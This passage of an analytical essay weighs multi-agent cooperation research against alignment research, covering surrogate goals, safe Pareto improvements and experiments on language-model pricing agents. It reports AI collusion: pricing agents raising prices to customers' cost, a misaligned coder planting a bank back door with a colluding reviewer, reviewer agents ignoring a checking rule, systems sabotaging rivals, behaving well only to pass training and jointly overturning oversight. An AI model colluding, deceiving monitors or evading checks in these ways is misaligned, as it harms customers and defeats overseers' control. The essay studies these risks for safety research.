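Events since then support parts of both views. Large companies do spend heavily on making their systems obey, as Critch predicted, but OpenAI still had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The commercial motive was strong enough to stop the launch but had not solved the problem of making the system obey.

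The argument that multi-agent safety is neglected depends on how much work other people will do, not on whether the two fields are complements or substitutes. Critch agreed in the 2021 exchange that, for a given release date, better alignment and better cooperation technology complement each other. He recommended that newcomers work on problems involving many people and many AI systems because he expected alignment to get plenty of attention. He did not want alignment researchers to switch unless they were naturally drawn to the other field.

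A week after Critch's failure story, Christiano published his own, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), about what he expected if alignment turned out to be hard. He called the two stories similar in many ways. A newsletter review observed that Critch presented the disaster as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented it as a failure of alignment. The reviewer thought fixing either failure would make the stories implausible. If so, the two lines of research are substitutes in preventing this kind of disaster, because success in either would be enough.

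The reviewer guessed that an additional technical researcher would do more good in alignment, other things being equal, but considered that difference minor compared with which topic the researcher finds more interesting.

### Not needed, or not needed yet

The claim that aligned AI will solve cooperation could mean that loyal, capable systems will get along without anyone researching how they should. It could also mean that the research is necessary, but that aligned AI can do it later and much faster. The second version is only an argument against people doing the research now.

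Suppose aligned assistants do research 20 times as fast as people. A project that would take people six years then takes the assistants about 16 weeks. Working on it today matters only if people will need the result before the assistants exist or within 16 weeks afterward, or if the assistants are never built.

The same reasoning gives a value for *x*. Suppose a crisis that comes before the assistants finish reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5, and a later one does no harm because the solution is ready. Then *x* is 0.9 if the chance of an early crisis is 20%, and 0.7 if it is 60%. Faster assistants therefore strengthen the case that the two kinds of research are substitutes, and dangers that arrive early weaken it.

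Alignment research is harder to postpone in this way, because people need AI assistants they can trust before they can hand work over to them. This is a reason to do alignment first even if cooperation research is no less important.

Clifton and colleagues, whose fault tree shows how aligned systems could still start wars, accept much of this argument. They concede that researchers should give low priority to questions that assistants could probably answer later. They recommend focusing on how to use aligned assistants to reduce conflict, and suggest writing a manual for the people who oversee them. The manual would explain how to train the systems not to make rash commitments, and perhaps which kinds of reasoning to forbid.

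A manual of this kind has to exist before the assistants do much thinking about conflict, because an assistant that has already made a binding threat can't undo it by doing good research afterwards. Clifton and colleagues also want to stop AI systems from distorting their overseers' judgement while they work on bargaining problems together. They note that AI may become incurably misaligned before it can help with such research. In that case, there would be no aligned assistants to do the postponed work.

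Torges (2021) goes further in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, claiming that people cannot safely leave it to AI systems to prevent catastrophic bargaining failures, and that today's developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that will succeed them. One possible reason is that far-sighted agents may enter a commitment race, binding themselves before they talk to anyone, whereas two companies can meet before either has made an irreversible threat.

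Developers who want to prevent conflict could build separate systems that are compatible with each other or a single joint system. Torges thinks the joint system seems better for the world, but that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones. He does not think either approach is guaranteed to succeed. A joint system also needs a rule for weighing its owners' interests, a problem Sourbut and colleagues call calibration. Good alignment with each owner does not provide that rule.

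Critch gives a political reason for starting early. Governments rarely demand what companies can plausibly call impossible. A company can more easily call a proposed law unreasonable if the method for auditing AI systems is ten years from discovery than if researchers have already published it. AI assistants might discover the method in a few weeks, but lawmakers would still need time to understand it, debate it and pass a law.

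He also calls it "a terrible idea" to leave questions about how society should make decisions to future AI, because people would be less able to tell whether its answers were reasonable. This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. If an assistant designs a protocol that stops either side from cheating, people may be able to check a proof or test the protocol on invented disputes. If it proposes a rule for dividing the gains from AI between rich and poor countries, no such test exists, and people who have not worked on the question would have little basis for disagreeing.

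## How alignment methods make cooperation research easier to apply

Many proposals for keeping AI systems out of disastrous conflicts start with a principal giving a system a particular disposition, such as a fear of some harmless event or a habit of keeping promises to strangers. Cooperation researchers work out which disposition would help, but they mostly rely on others to find ways to instill it and check that the system has it. Alignment researchers try to develop those methods, so progress in alignment lets a year of cooperation research achieve more, which is the research-cost effect.

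### Bargaining as if the fight were real

In the demand game, each side gets 50 units if both make moderate demands. If one makes a hard demand and the other a moderate one, they get 70 and 30. If both make hard demands, each gets 20. Suppose the principals arrange in advance that after two hard demands a mediator will divide the 100 units peacefully for a fee of 20. Each side then gets 40 when both make hard demands, and the other payoffs stay the same.

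The principals gain only if their agents bargain as they would have before. If the agents take into account that two hard demands now give each principal 40, a hard demand is always better, because it brings 40 instead of 30 against a hard rival and 70 instead of 50 against a moderate one. Both agents then make hard demands, and each principal gets 40, even if the agents would otherwise have settled on 50 each. To avoid this, the agents must keep reasoning as if two hard demands gave each principal 20. If each agent is then hard two thirds of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the principals get about 45.6 each on average instead of 36.7.

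This is a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send its army. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only a political leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

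The countries could pay human commissioners according to the altered values. An AI system has no salary, so the proposal depends on alignment, because the principal must train or instruct the system to care about those values. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the delegates have no conflicting aims of their own and that each side can see the other's binding instructions.

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it a year later. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner leaves the local market. The owner can give his AI agent the additional goal of preventing the rival from burning $100. If the agent gives in to both threats equally often, the rival loses nothing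 by threatening to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses, the rival can burn the money without hurting the owner.

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. A goal that makes them more attractive encourages extortion, while one that makes them less attractive may lead threateners to punish the principal for adopting it. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this balance is difficult to get right because neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is.

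The scheme would fail if the agent cared only about its principal's goals. It would know that its principal doesn't mind the rival burning money, so it would have good reason to refuse the rival's demands, and a rival who foresaw this would go back to threatening the advertisements. The principal needs an agent that reliably holds a goal he does not share, gives it the right weight, and ignores it when nobody is making a threat.

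### Trying it on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether current techniques can produce such an agent. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner, or to burn its own money, unless he buys a listing in its directory. They wanted a model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary threat before the intervention.

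Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did splitting the job into three separate prompts. The first asked whether a message contained a threat to burn money, the second translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and the third asked for a response to the translation. The model choosing the response was therefore never told that the original threat was harmless. The researchers had worried that telling it this would make it less likely to give in.

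They also tested 1,216 situations in which a surrogate goal should make no difference because money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash.

| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Approximate change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation in the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 percentage points |
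| Fine-tuning | Closest | 9 points |
| Three separate prompts | Nearly as close | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The results suggest that people can instil a surrogate goal this simple without changing much else. But the models were old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might also run advertisements of its own. The researchers also first had to write instructions to correct the models' ordinary responses to threats, because some models tended never to give in and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

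The experiment included no threatener, so it does not show whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and act on that belief. The three-prompt method places the disposition in a program around the model, not in the model itself. Such a program would be easier for an outsider to inspect, but also easier for the owner to switch off.

### Changing the stakes instead of the agent

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, achieve something similar without changing the agents' goals. Their agents play a "token game", in which each writes down a move that has no effect by itself. The principals have already committed to act in a certain way for each combination of moves, and sometimes to make payments. The payments are set so that every agent faces the same strategic choice as before but every outcome is better.

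The two principals in the demand game can't do this by themselves. Three of the four outcomes already share out all 100 units, so neither principal can gain in those outcomes unless the other loses. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside party. For example, the principals could sign a contract with an insurer in which they agree to divide the units peacefully whatever their agents write down.

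| Agents' demands | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both moderate | 50, 50 | 52, 52 | Pays 4 |
| One hard, one moderate | 70, 30 | 70, 34 | Pays 4 |
| Both hard | 20, 20 | 25, 25 | Receives 50 |

Under the contract, each payoff is nine tenths of the old one plus 7, so the agents have no reason to bargain differently. A hard demand is still better only if the rival has less than a two-thirds chance of being hard. The insurer profits on average if both agents are hard more than about 7% of the time. If both are hard in four cases out of nine, as in the equilibrium above, the insurer makes 20 units on average, and the principals could charge it up to that much for the contract.

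These agents pursue only their principals' real interests, so ordinary loyalty is enough. Even versions of the same idea in cooperation research therefore differ in how much they depend on alignment. The scheme still needs courts or some other means of enforcing the contract. It also needs an insurer who trusts the agents not to secretly agree on moderate demands and collect 4 units every time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that in randomly generated games, their extensions, especially payments between the players, made safe improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did.

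### Promises that a stranger can check

Commitments and disclosure depend on alignment research in a different way, because other people must be able to tell what a system will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their users. The first user gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second user gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each of them 1, and failing to meet gives them nothing. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, the users don't meet.

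The proposed solution is a program that can renegotiate. It makes the same demand it would have made anyway, but if the demands clash and the other program has a matching rule, both switch to slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the users' beliefs, each user expects to do at least as well with such a program as without it. Each is then guaranteed at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which is 1 here and would be 30 in the demand game.

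An assistant with the fallback may demand more because it knows a clash will do little damage. Other parties will therefore want to check that its demands are no higher than they would have been without the fallback. In the model, each program can read the other's source code exactly and work out how the other would have behaved against a different opponent.

People cannot do this with a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and having a copy of them reveals little about how the model will treat an unfamiliar opponent. Interpretability research would help. A tool that shows the baker whether her assistant will keep her rent limit secret might also show the landlord whether that assistant will keep a promise to him.

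Besides this tool, the landlord needs to know that the assistant he inspected is the one now bargaining with his own, and the baker will want a way to prove this without revealing her limit. Developers inspecting their own systems rarely face either problem, so alignment research is unlikely to solve them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes another approach, using commitments that people can check afterwards. These require less insight into a system's reasoning, but there must still be a penalty for breaking them.

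Verification could also make fair-minded AI systems practical. In the farmers' well example, either farmer gains by secretly swapping a fair-minded system for a loyal one. In their 2022 work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton and colleagues note that Cooperative AI could help self-interested principals credibly commit to building agents that care about others. Each farmer could promise to keep a fair-minded system for as long as the neighbour does. This would take an alignment method that makes the system fair-minded and an inspection method that shows the neighbour it still is.

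### Training agents not to fight

Training can also unintentionally make agents more willing to fight. Suppose a developer trains agents on the demand game and rewards each for its own payoff minus its rival's. Each agent scores 0 if both make hard demands or both make moderate ones. If only one makes a hard demand, it scores 40 and the other scores −40. A hard demand is then better whatever the rival does, and the agents learn that the ruinous fight between two hard demands is no worse than an equal split. Rewarding each agent only for its own payoff does not teach them this.

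Clifton and colleagues recommend training environments that do not favour such preferences. They also propose ways to learn what people want while correcting for errors in how people judge bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk now has a research agenda on spite, sadism and punitiveness in language models. Its researchers study "personas", bundles of traits that tend to occur together, partly to predict how a trait picked up in one setting will show up in others. Alignment researchers worry about how every disposition they train will show up in new settings, so their methods carry over directly.

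There is little evidence so far that developers can train a lasting cooperative disposition. Affonso found that cooperation differs widely between developers, which suggests that training matters, but not that anyone can choose the result. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni plans to test whether background material on safe Pareto improvements makes models bargain better. DiGiovanni also reports, from informal experience at the Center on Long-Term Risk, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even with a lot of background.

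The manual that Clifton and colleagues want for overseers of aligned AI systems also depends on alignment, because advice on training systems not to make rash commitments is useful only to overseers whose training methods work.

### Models that argue with each other

Help also flows in the other direction. Some alignment researchers have proposed supervising capable models through debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Training rewards the copy that convinces the judge. These researchers hope that people can recognise a flaw once someone points it out, even if they could not have found it themselves. For example, if one copy claimed that the new delivery clause in the baker's lease was harmless, the other could point out that deliveries might wake the tenant upstairs.

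Multi-agent research can help to answer whether honest arguments tend to win such contests, since this is partly a question about games between agents. It can help in the same way when one model reviews another's work. In the four-outcome model, progress on interaction would then make success in alignment more likely.

These methods work only if the two copies remain opponents. A general disposition to help other AI systems might prevent fights between the baker's assistant and the landlord's, but it could also lead a debater to keep quiet about its opponent's mistakes. Developers would need to train for cooperation in some settings and competition in others.

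### When the two fields get in each other's way

A system with a surrogate goal can still be aligned in Christiano's sense if its principal chose the goal knowingly, because the system is doing what he wants. But the system cares about something its principal does not, which looks like the kind of fault that alignment researchers try to remove, and a general safety rule may not make an exception for it. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, no one could approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could not adopt one, however much suffering it might prevent.

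The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting people is impossible. A system with aims of its own could use that exception to excuse other changes, so developers would have to trust its motives before allowing the exception. In this case, a crude alignment rule makes cooperation research harder to apply, and better alignment methods would make it easier.

Better tools for making commitments also help those who want to coerce others. A method that reliably trains a system to renegotiate can just as reliably train it never to back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* acknowledges that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

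DiGiovanni warns that credible commitments could lead to the races Kokotajlo describes. A promise to back down if the demands clash might not prevent a race, because the other side could exploit it by demanding more. DiGiovanni therefore wants research to advance cooperative commitments faster than other kinds. Alignment methods make both kinds easier to install, so their net effect depends partly on which kind principals choose.

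### Cooperation that needs no alignment method

The baker and the landlord can avoid an empty shop by agreeing that an arbitrator will set the rent if their assistants miss the deadline. Countries can pass climate laws that bind them only if others pass similar ones, as DiGiovanni and colleagues mention. Neither arrangement requires anyone to shape or read an AI system's motives, so better alignment methods do little to make research on them more productive.

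This limits how far the research-cost effect can offset a falling payoff. In the earlier example where alignment alone achieves most of the value, a year of multi-agent work had to become about 2.3 times as productive to keep its value as alignment progressed. If alignment methods help only the projects that produce two fifths of what the field achieves today, those projects would have to become about 4.3 times as productive. Such a gain is plausible for work on surrogate goals, which is barely usable without a reliable way to instil them, but much less plausible for work on the insurer's contract.

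## What multi-agent research is worth when AI systems are misaligned or collude

Arbitrators and insurance contracts could help people even if their AI systems were unreliable. Other multi-agent work might achieve nothing or do harm without alignment. In the four-outcome model, the question is how *y*, the value of solving only the interaction problems, compares with *z*, the value of solving neither problem.

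### Skills that also help conspirators

Suppose one AI system writes software for a bank and another reviews it. The writer is misaligned and would like to leave a back door, a hidden way into the program that it could use later. It estimates a 30% chance that the reviewer is also misaligned and would keep quiet. If the writer gains 10 when the back door gets through and loses 10 when the reviewer exposes it, trying yields 3 − 7 = −4 on average, so it writes honest code.

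Suppose researchers perfect the kind of conditional disclosure that Di Giovanni and Clifton proposed for bargaining, in which an agent reveals its intentions only if the other would do the same and then cooperate. The writer could then find out whether the reviewer is an ally without exposing itself to an honest one. It would leave a back door in the 30% of cases where the reviewer is an ally and risk nothing in the rest. The method that would help the baker's and the landlord's assistants trust each other would also remove the distrust that protected the bank.

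The mirror-image version of the farmers' dilemma has the same result. Misaligned pumping systems learn to cooperate and leave the farmers worse off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated a good deal using only an improvised message channel, which suggests that capable systems may not need much help from researchers to cooperate. If they would learn to conspire anyway, cooperation research adds little to the danger and *y* is close to *z*.

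Even a small harm from cooperation research can matter if alignment alone would secure most of the value. When *z* is 0, cooperation research does good on balance only if the chance of solving alignment is above −*y*/(1 − *x* − *y*), which is one in three when *x* = 0.9 and *y* = −0.05.

### Faithful pricing agents and the customers who pay

Agents can also collude while serving their principals well. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave each of two competing firms a language-model agent to set its prices. In each of a run's 300 rounds, an agent saw its own sales and profits and both firms' prices from the previous 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself the round before. It did not know how demand depended on price, and it could communicate with its rival only by setting prices.

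The researchers instructed GPT-4 to maximise the user's long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. In one version of the instructions they also warned against undermining profitability, and in the other they added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times.

A unit costs 1 to make. Firms that competed normally would charge 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. With the hint about undercutting, the agents charged 1.69 on average in the last 50 rounds. With the warning about profitability, they charged more, sometimes above 1.92, and earned close to a monopolist's profit. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price.

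The farmers' payoffs help explain how firms can do this without an agreement. Suppose two shops each earn 3 a week if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A shop that undercuts its rival gains 2 that week, but loses 2 in every later week if the rival responds by charging the low price for good. If the shop values money next week at a fraction *d* of the same amount today, the later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*). They exceed the gain when *d* is above a half, so patient shops keep their prices high.

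Fish and colleagues found signs of this reasoning. They reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 trials, the next price was 0.039 higher on average. That is under a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation.

If two farmers sharing a well reasoned as the shops do, they would save the well, and everyone would call it cooperation. When the shops cooperate, their customers, who have no agent in the game, pay higher prices. This can happen without anyone intending it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not, so a merchant who checked first could still overcharge people in good faith.

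Each agent did what its principal asked, so these experiments provide more evidence about *x*, the value of alignment alone, than about *y*. They also show that better cooperation would not necessarily solve the interaction problems, since agents with better cooperative skills and the same instructions might hold prices closer to 1.92.

### How easily the collusion breaks

Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports a weaker effect in a replication with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1. With the warning about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the hint about undercutting, 29% ended above the competitive price.

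Collusion is also weaker when sellers differ in certain ways. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that seeks immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
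| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The shops' arithmetic explains the second row, because a seller who cares little about next week has little reason to fear a price war. Sellers who cannot see each other's past prices cannot reliably punish undercutting. Using models of different sizes did not help customers, though, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

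These markets are simulations with a few sellers and an invented demand curve. Real markets could be worse, because agents may be able to talk to each other, or better, because sellers differ in many ways at once.

Consumers can be harmed even when rival sellers do not collude with each other. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated AI shopping agents with known biases, such as favouring products in certain positions. The platform, which ranked the products, and the sellers, who described them, each learned to exploit those biases. Their strategies reinforced each other, and together did more than twice the harm to consumers that they would have done without that reinforcement. A shopping agent without the biases would give the platform and sellers nothing to exploit, so in this case better single-agent research could reduce the need for multi-agent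 remedies.

### Encouraging cooperation without collusion

Researchers cannot distinguish cooperation from collusion by the skills involved. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses a definition of collusion that depends on whether the platform operator judges that other agents or outsiders are harmed. Applying such a definition requires knowing who is affected, which the agents may not know.

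One approach is to build tools for cooperation that leave a record. For example, a protocol might enforce a promise between two agents only if their principals and a regulator can read it. The baker and the landlord would lose little, provided the record omitted their private limits, and the bank's two systems could not use the protocol to arrange a back door. This would not stop the pricing agents from coordinating, because they do so through public prices.

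Another approach is to change the setting. Garra tried three remedies on the pricing agents. A warning in their instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from their profits, an idea based on economic models of how fines affect cartels, brought prices close to that level and closed the gap between the two sets of instructions. Adding a third seller that behaved at random worked best, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with such a seller.

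But the conditions that help sellers collude also help farmers conserve a shared well. Farmers will find it harder to keep an agreement to limit pumping if they cannot see how much their neighbours pump, or if they care only about this year's crop. A regulator who wants less collusion among shops and more cooperation among farmers needs a different policy for each. Choosing those policies requires research on the design of particular markets, not general research on making agents more cooperative.

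### Training that rewards a rival's failure

Clifton and colleagues argue that some work on conflict would help even if alignment failed. They concede that it would be hard to steer a misaligned system's conduct in any particular direction, but they hope developers can at least avoid training it to want others to do badly.

One thought experiment adapts an earlier one about SmartVault, an AI system that guards a vault and reports to people on what is happening inside. SmartVault may learn to tell the truth or to say whatever its overseers will approve of. In the adapted version, the overseers train two such systems in a shared environment and keep whichever earns more reward. Each can either improve its own reports, which raises its score by 2 points, or interfere with the other's cameras, which lowers the other's score by 3. Interference gives the larger lead, so the overseers keep the system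 that interferes. As in the demand game, this may teach the systems to want each other to fail. Rewarding each system only for its own score avoids this.

This prediction holds whatever the systems end up wanting for themselves. Whether SmartVault wants to be truthful, to be praised or to get something nobody has thought of, harming a rival's chances of approval helps it survive the selection. Clifton and colleagues compare this to human evolution. An observer could not easily have predicted which stand-ins for leaving descendants people would come to care about. But the observer might have predicted, from how early humans competed and depended on each other, that people would sometimes want to help others and sometimes to hurt them.

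The remedy has to come early, because rewards no longer shape a system's goals in the same way once it understands that it is in training and behaves well only to get through it. The spite also has to carry over from one rival to others before it can cause trouble in the wider world. Clifton and colleagues think this is more likely if a system trains in several competitive environments, because "work out what the other one wants and prevent it" is a simpler rule than a separate grudge against each opponent.

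Hostility between misaligned AI systems sometimes protects people, because a system that wants its rival to fail has a reason to report that its rival is lying. If training removes this spite but leaves both systems misaligned, they may find it easier to deceive their overseers together. Reducing spite therefore helps most if the main danger is a ruinous war between AI systems, and may do harm if the main danger is that they unite against people.

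The benefit also depends on how bad the worst outcomes could be. Suppose removing spite cuts the chance of a catastrophic conflict between misaligned systems from 2% to 1%. If the conflict is worth −1, on the scale where complete success is worth 1, *y* exceeds *z* by only 0.01. If it is worth −50, as in the earlier example of a carried-out threat, the difference is 0.5.

### Institutions in place of good character

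Damages and new competitors changed how the pricing agents behaved without changing the agents themselves. Societies constrain people in much the same way. Banks, for example, hire strangers of unknown character and rely on audits, references and the threat of prison. If institutions could contain imperfect AI systems as well as they contain imperfect people, solving the interaction problems would achieve much of what alignment is meant to achieve.

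*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), describes what such institutions might look like. They think general intelligence may first emerge from many specialised agents that trade services, with no single agent able to do everything. They propose a controlled market in which each agent has a lasting reputation and an identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous, and a small tax on each interaction would discourage spam.

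An agent would also have to post a bond before taking on risky work, and would lose it if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent could make $1,000 by cheating and keep the money even if caught, and overseers catch one cheat in five. With a bond of more than $5,000, cheating would lose money on average. This also works on a misaligned agent, as long as it wants money for something.

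Outside the market, Tomašev and colleagues want clear legal liability, compulsory insurance with higher premiums for riskier agents, and "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check that agents meet public safety goals. The idea of regulatory markets comes from Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

A closed market is easier to control than an open one, but an agent that cannot affect the outside world is of little use. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how freely they connect with the human economy. It treats an unplanned and open economy as the default, so its proposal requires people to build something different.

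Tomašev and colleagues require every agent in the market to be individually aligned, reliable under attack and easy to stop, and they rely on market rules only for the risks that remain. They worry that safer agents will lose business because safety checks make them slower and more expensive, so they suggest certificates that let safe agents charge more. Such certificates would give companies a commercial reason to pay for alignment, which makes the two fields complements.

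### Whether the safeguards fail together

Tomašev and colleagues combine four layers of defence and say that these would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous act in ten. If the misses are independent, all four layers miss the same act once in 10,000 cases. If half of each layer's misses instead come from a flaw that all four share, all four miss the same act in at least 5% of cases, which is at least 500 times as often.

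A shared flaw is plausible because AI systems would do much of the monitoring. The agents, the judges that decide whether an agent has kept a contract, and the programs that look for collusion might all be versions of a few developers' models. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents built on the same model have the advantage of being less likely to conflict with each other. But a monitor built on that model would also be more likely to miss what the agents miss, or to be biased in their favour.

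Choosing monitors from different developers may not be enough to prevent collusion. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's code. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after reading the partner's complete test log, but the logs were at least 2,000 characters long and each message could hold only 200. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject everything. Agents earned points for verdicts that matched the work's actual quality, which usually meant accepting it, and pairs learned to ignore the rule.

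Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents at the point where each agent had accepted the other's work twice, then resumed each history with one change. The pairs ran on GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Told the agents that the points had stopped | Both still accepted in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model |
| Replaced one agent with a fresh one and stopped the points | The old agent often kept accepting, but the newcomer never did |
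| Replaced one agent with a different company's model and kept the points | Mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs |
| Erased both agents' memories and stopped the points | Mutual acceptance ended in every pair |
| Let the agents send complete logs, and planted faulty work | The agent reviewing it accepted it in 2 of 135 cases |

Mutual checks between AI systems can thus break down without the agents conspiring, and replacing one offender does not restore the checks while the incentive remains. But this collusion was mild, since the rule was impossible to follow, most of the work the agents approved was presumably sound, and they did their job properly as soon as they could. That last result favours institutional design, because a better-designed rule worked immediately where a penalty without explanation had made no significant difference, but it does not show that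 monitors would resist agents with a serious reason to deceive them.

### Agents too strong to punish

Institutions also depend on a balance of power. Courts can deter a dishonest banker because the banker cannot overpower the police. If an AI agent could make $10 million by cheating, the bond in the example above would have to exceed $50 million. No bond would deter an agent that could take over the account holding it.

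Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting how much computing power and influence any agent or group of agents may accumulate, and monitoring for groups that suddenly become much more capable. They acknowledge that people may not be able to check decisions at the speed and volume of an AI economy. Enforcement also needs a central system, and a powerful group of people or AI agents might take control of it and use it against everyone else.

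The comparison with human institutions is therefore most convincing when many agents have similar abilities, most of them gain from keeping the rules, and honest ones can expose the rest. It is least convincing if one system becomes far more capable than the others, or if many misaligned systems find that they would gain more by overturning the institutions together than by keeping the rules. Multi-agent research that makes agents better at cooperating increases the risk that they will do this, so people who design institutions have a reason to be wary of it.

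Institutions might still reduce the number of agents that need to be aligned. A market of a thousand agents might be safe if a few dozen overseers were reliably aligned, just as one trustworthy safety lead might control a team of less reliable coders.

### What each view implies for *y*

The table gives illustrative numbers for these views. It fixes *z* = 0 and *x* = 0.7 and varies only the value of cooperation work among misaligned systems.

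| View | *y* | Cross-effect | Value of multi-agent work when *a* = 0.2 | Value of multi-agent work when *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative skills help misaligned systems conspire | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Less spite prevents some ruinous conflicts | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Institutions work, but their safeguards often fail together | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Institutions contain most misaligned systems | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

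Alignment and multi-agent research are substitutes only if *y* − *z* exceeds 1 − *x*, which happens only in the last row. This means that solving the interaction problems must do more good among misaligned systems than among aligned ones. Institutions could be useful without alignment and still not meet this condition.

How high *y* has to be depends on how dangerous obedient AI systems would be by themselves. Someone who thinks they would mostly serve warlords and monopolists might put *x* at 0.2. Institutions that achieved 0.6 without alignment would then still complement alignment, with a cross-effect of +0.2, because they would add even more value if the systems were aligned.
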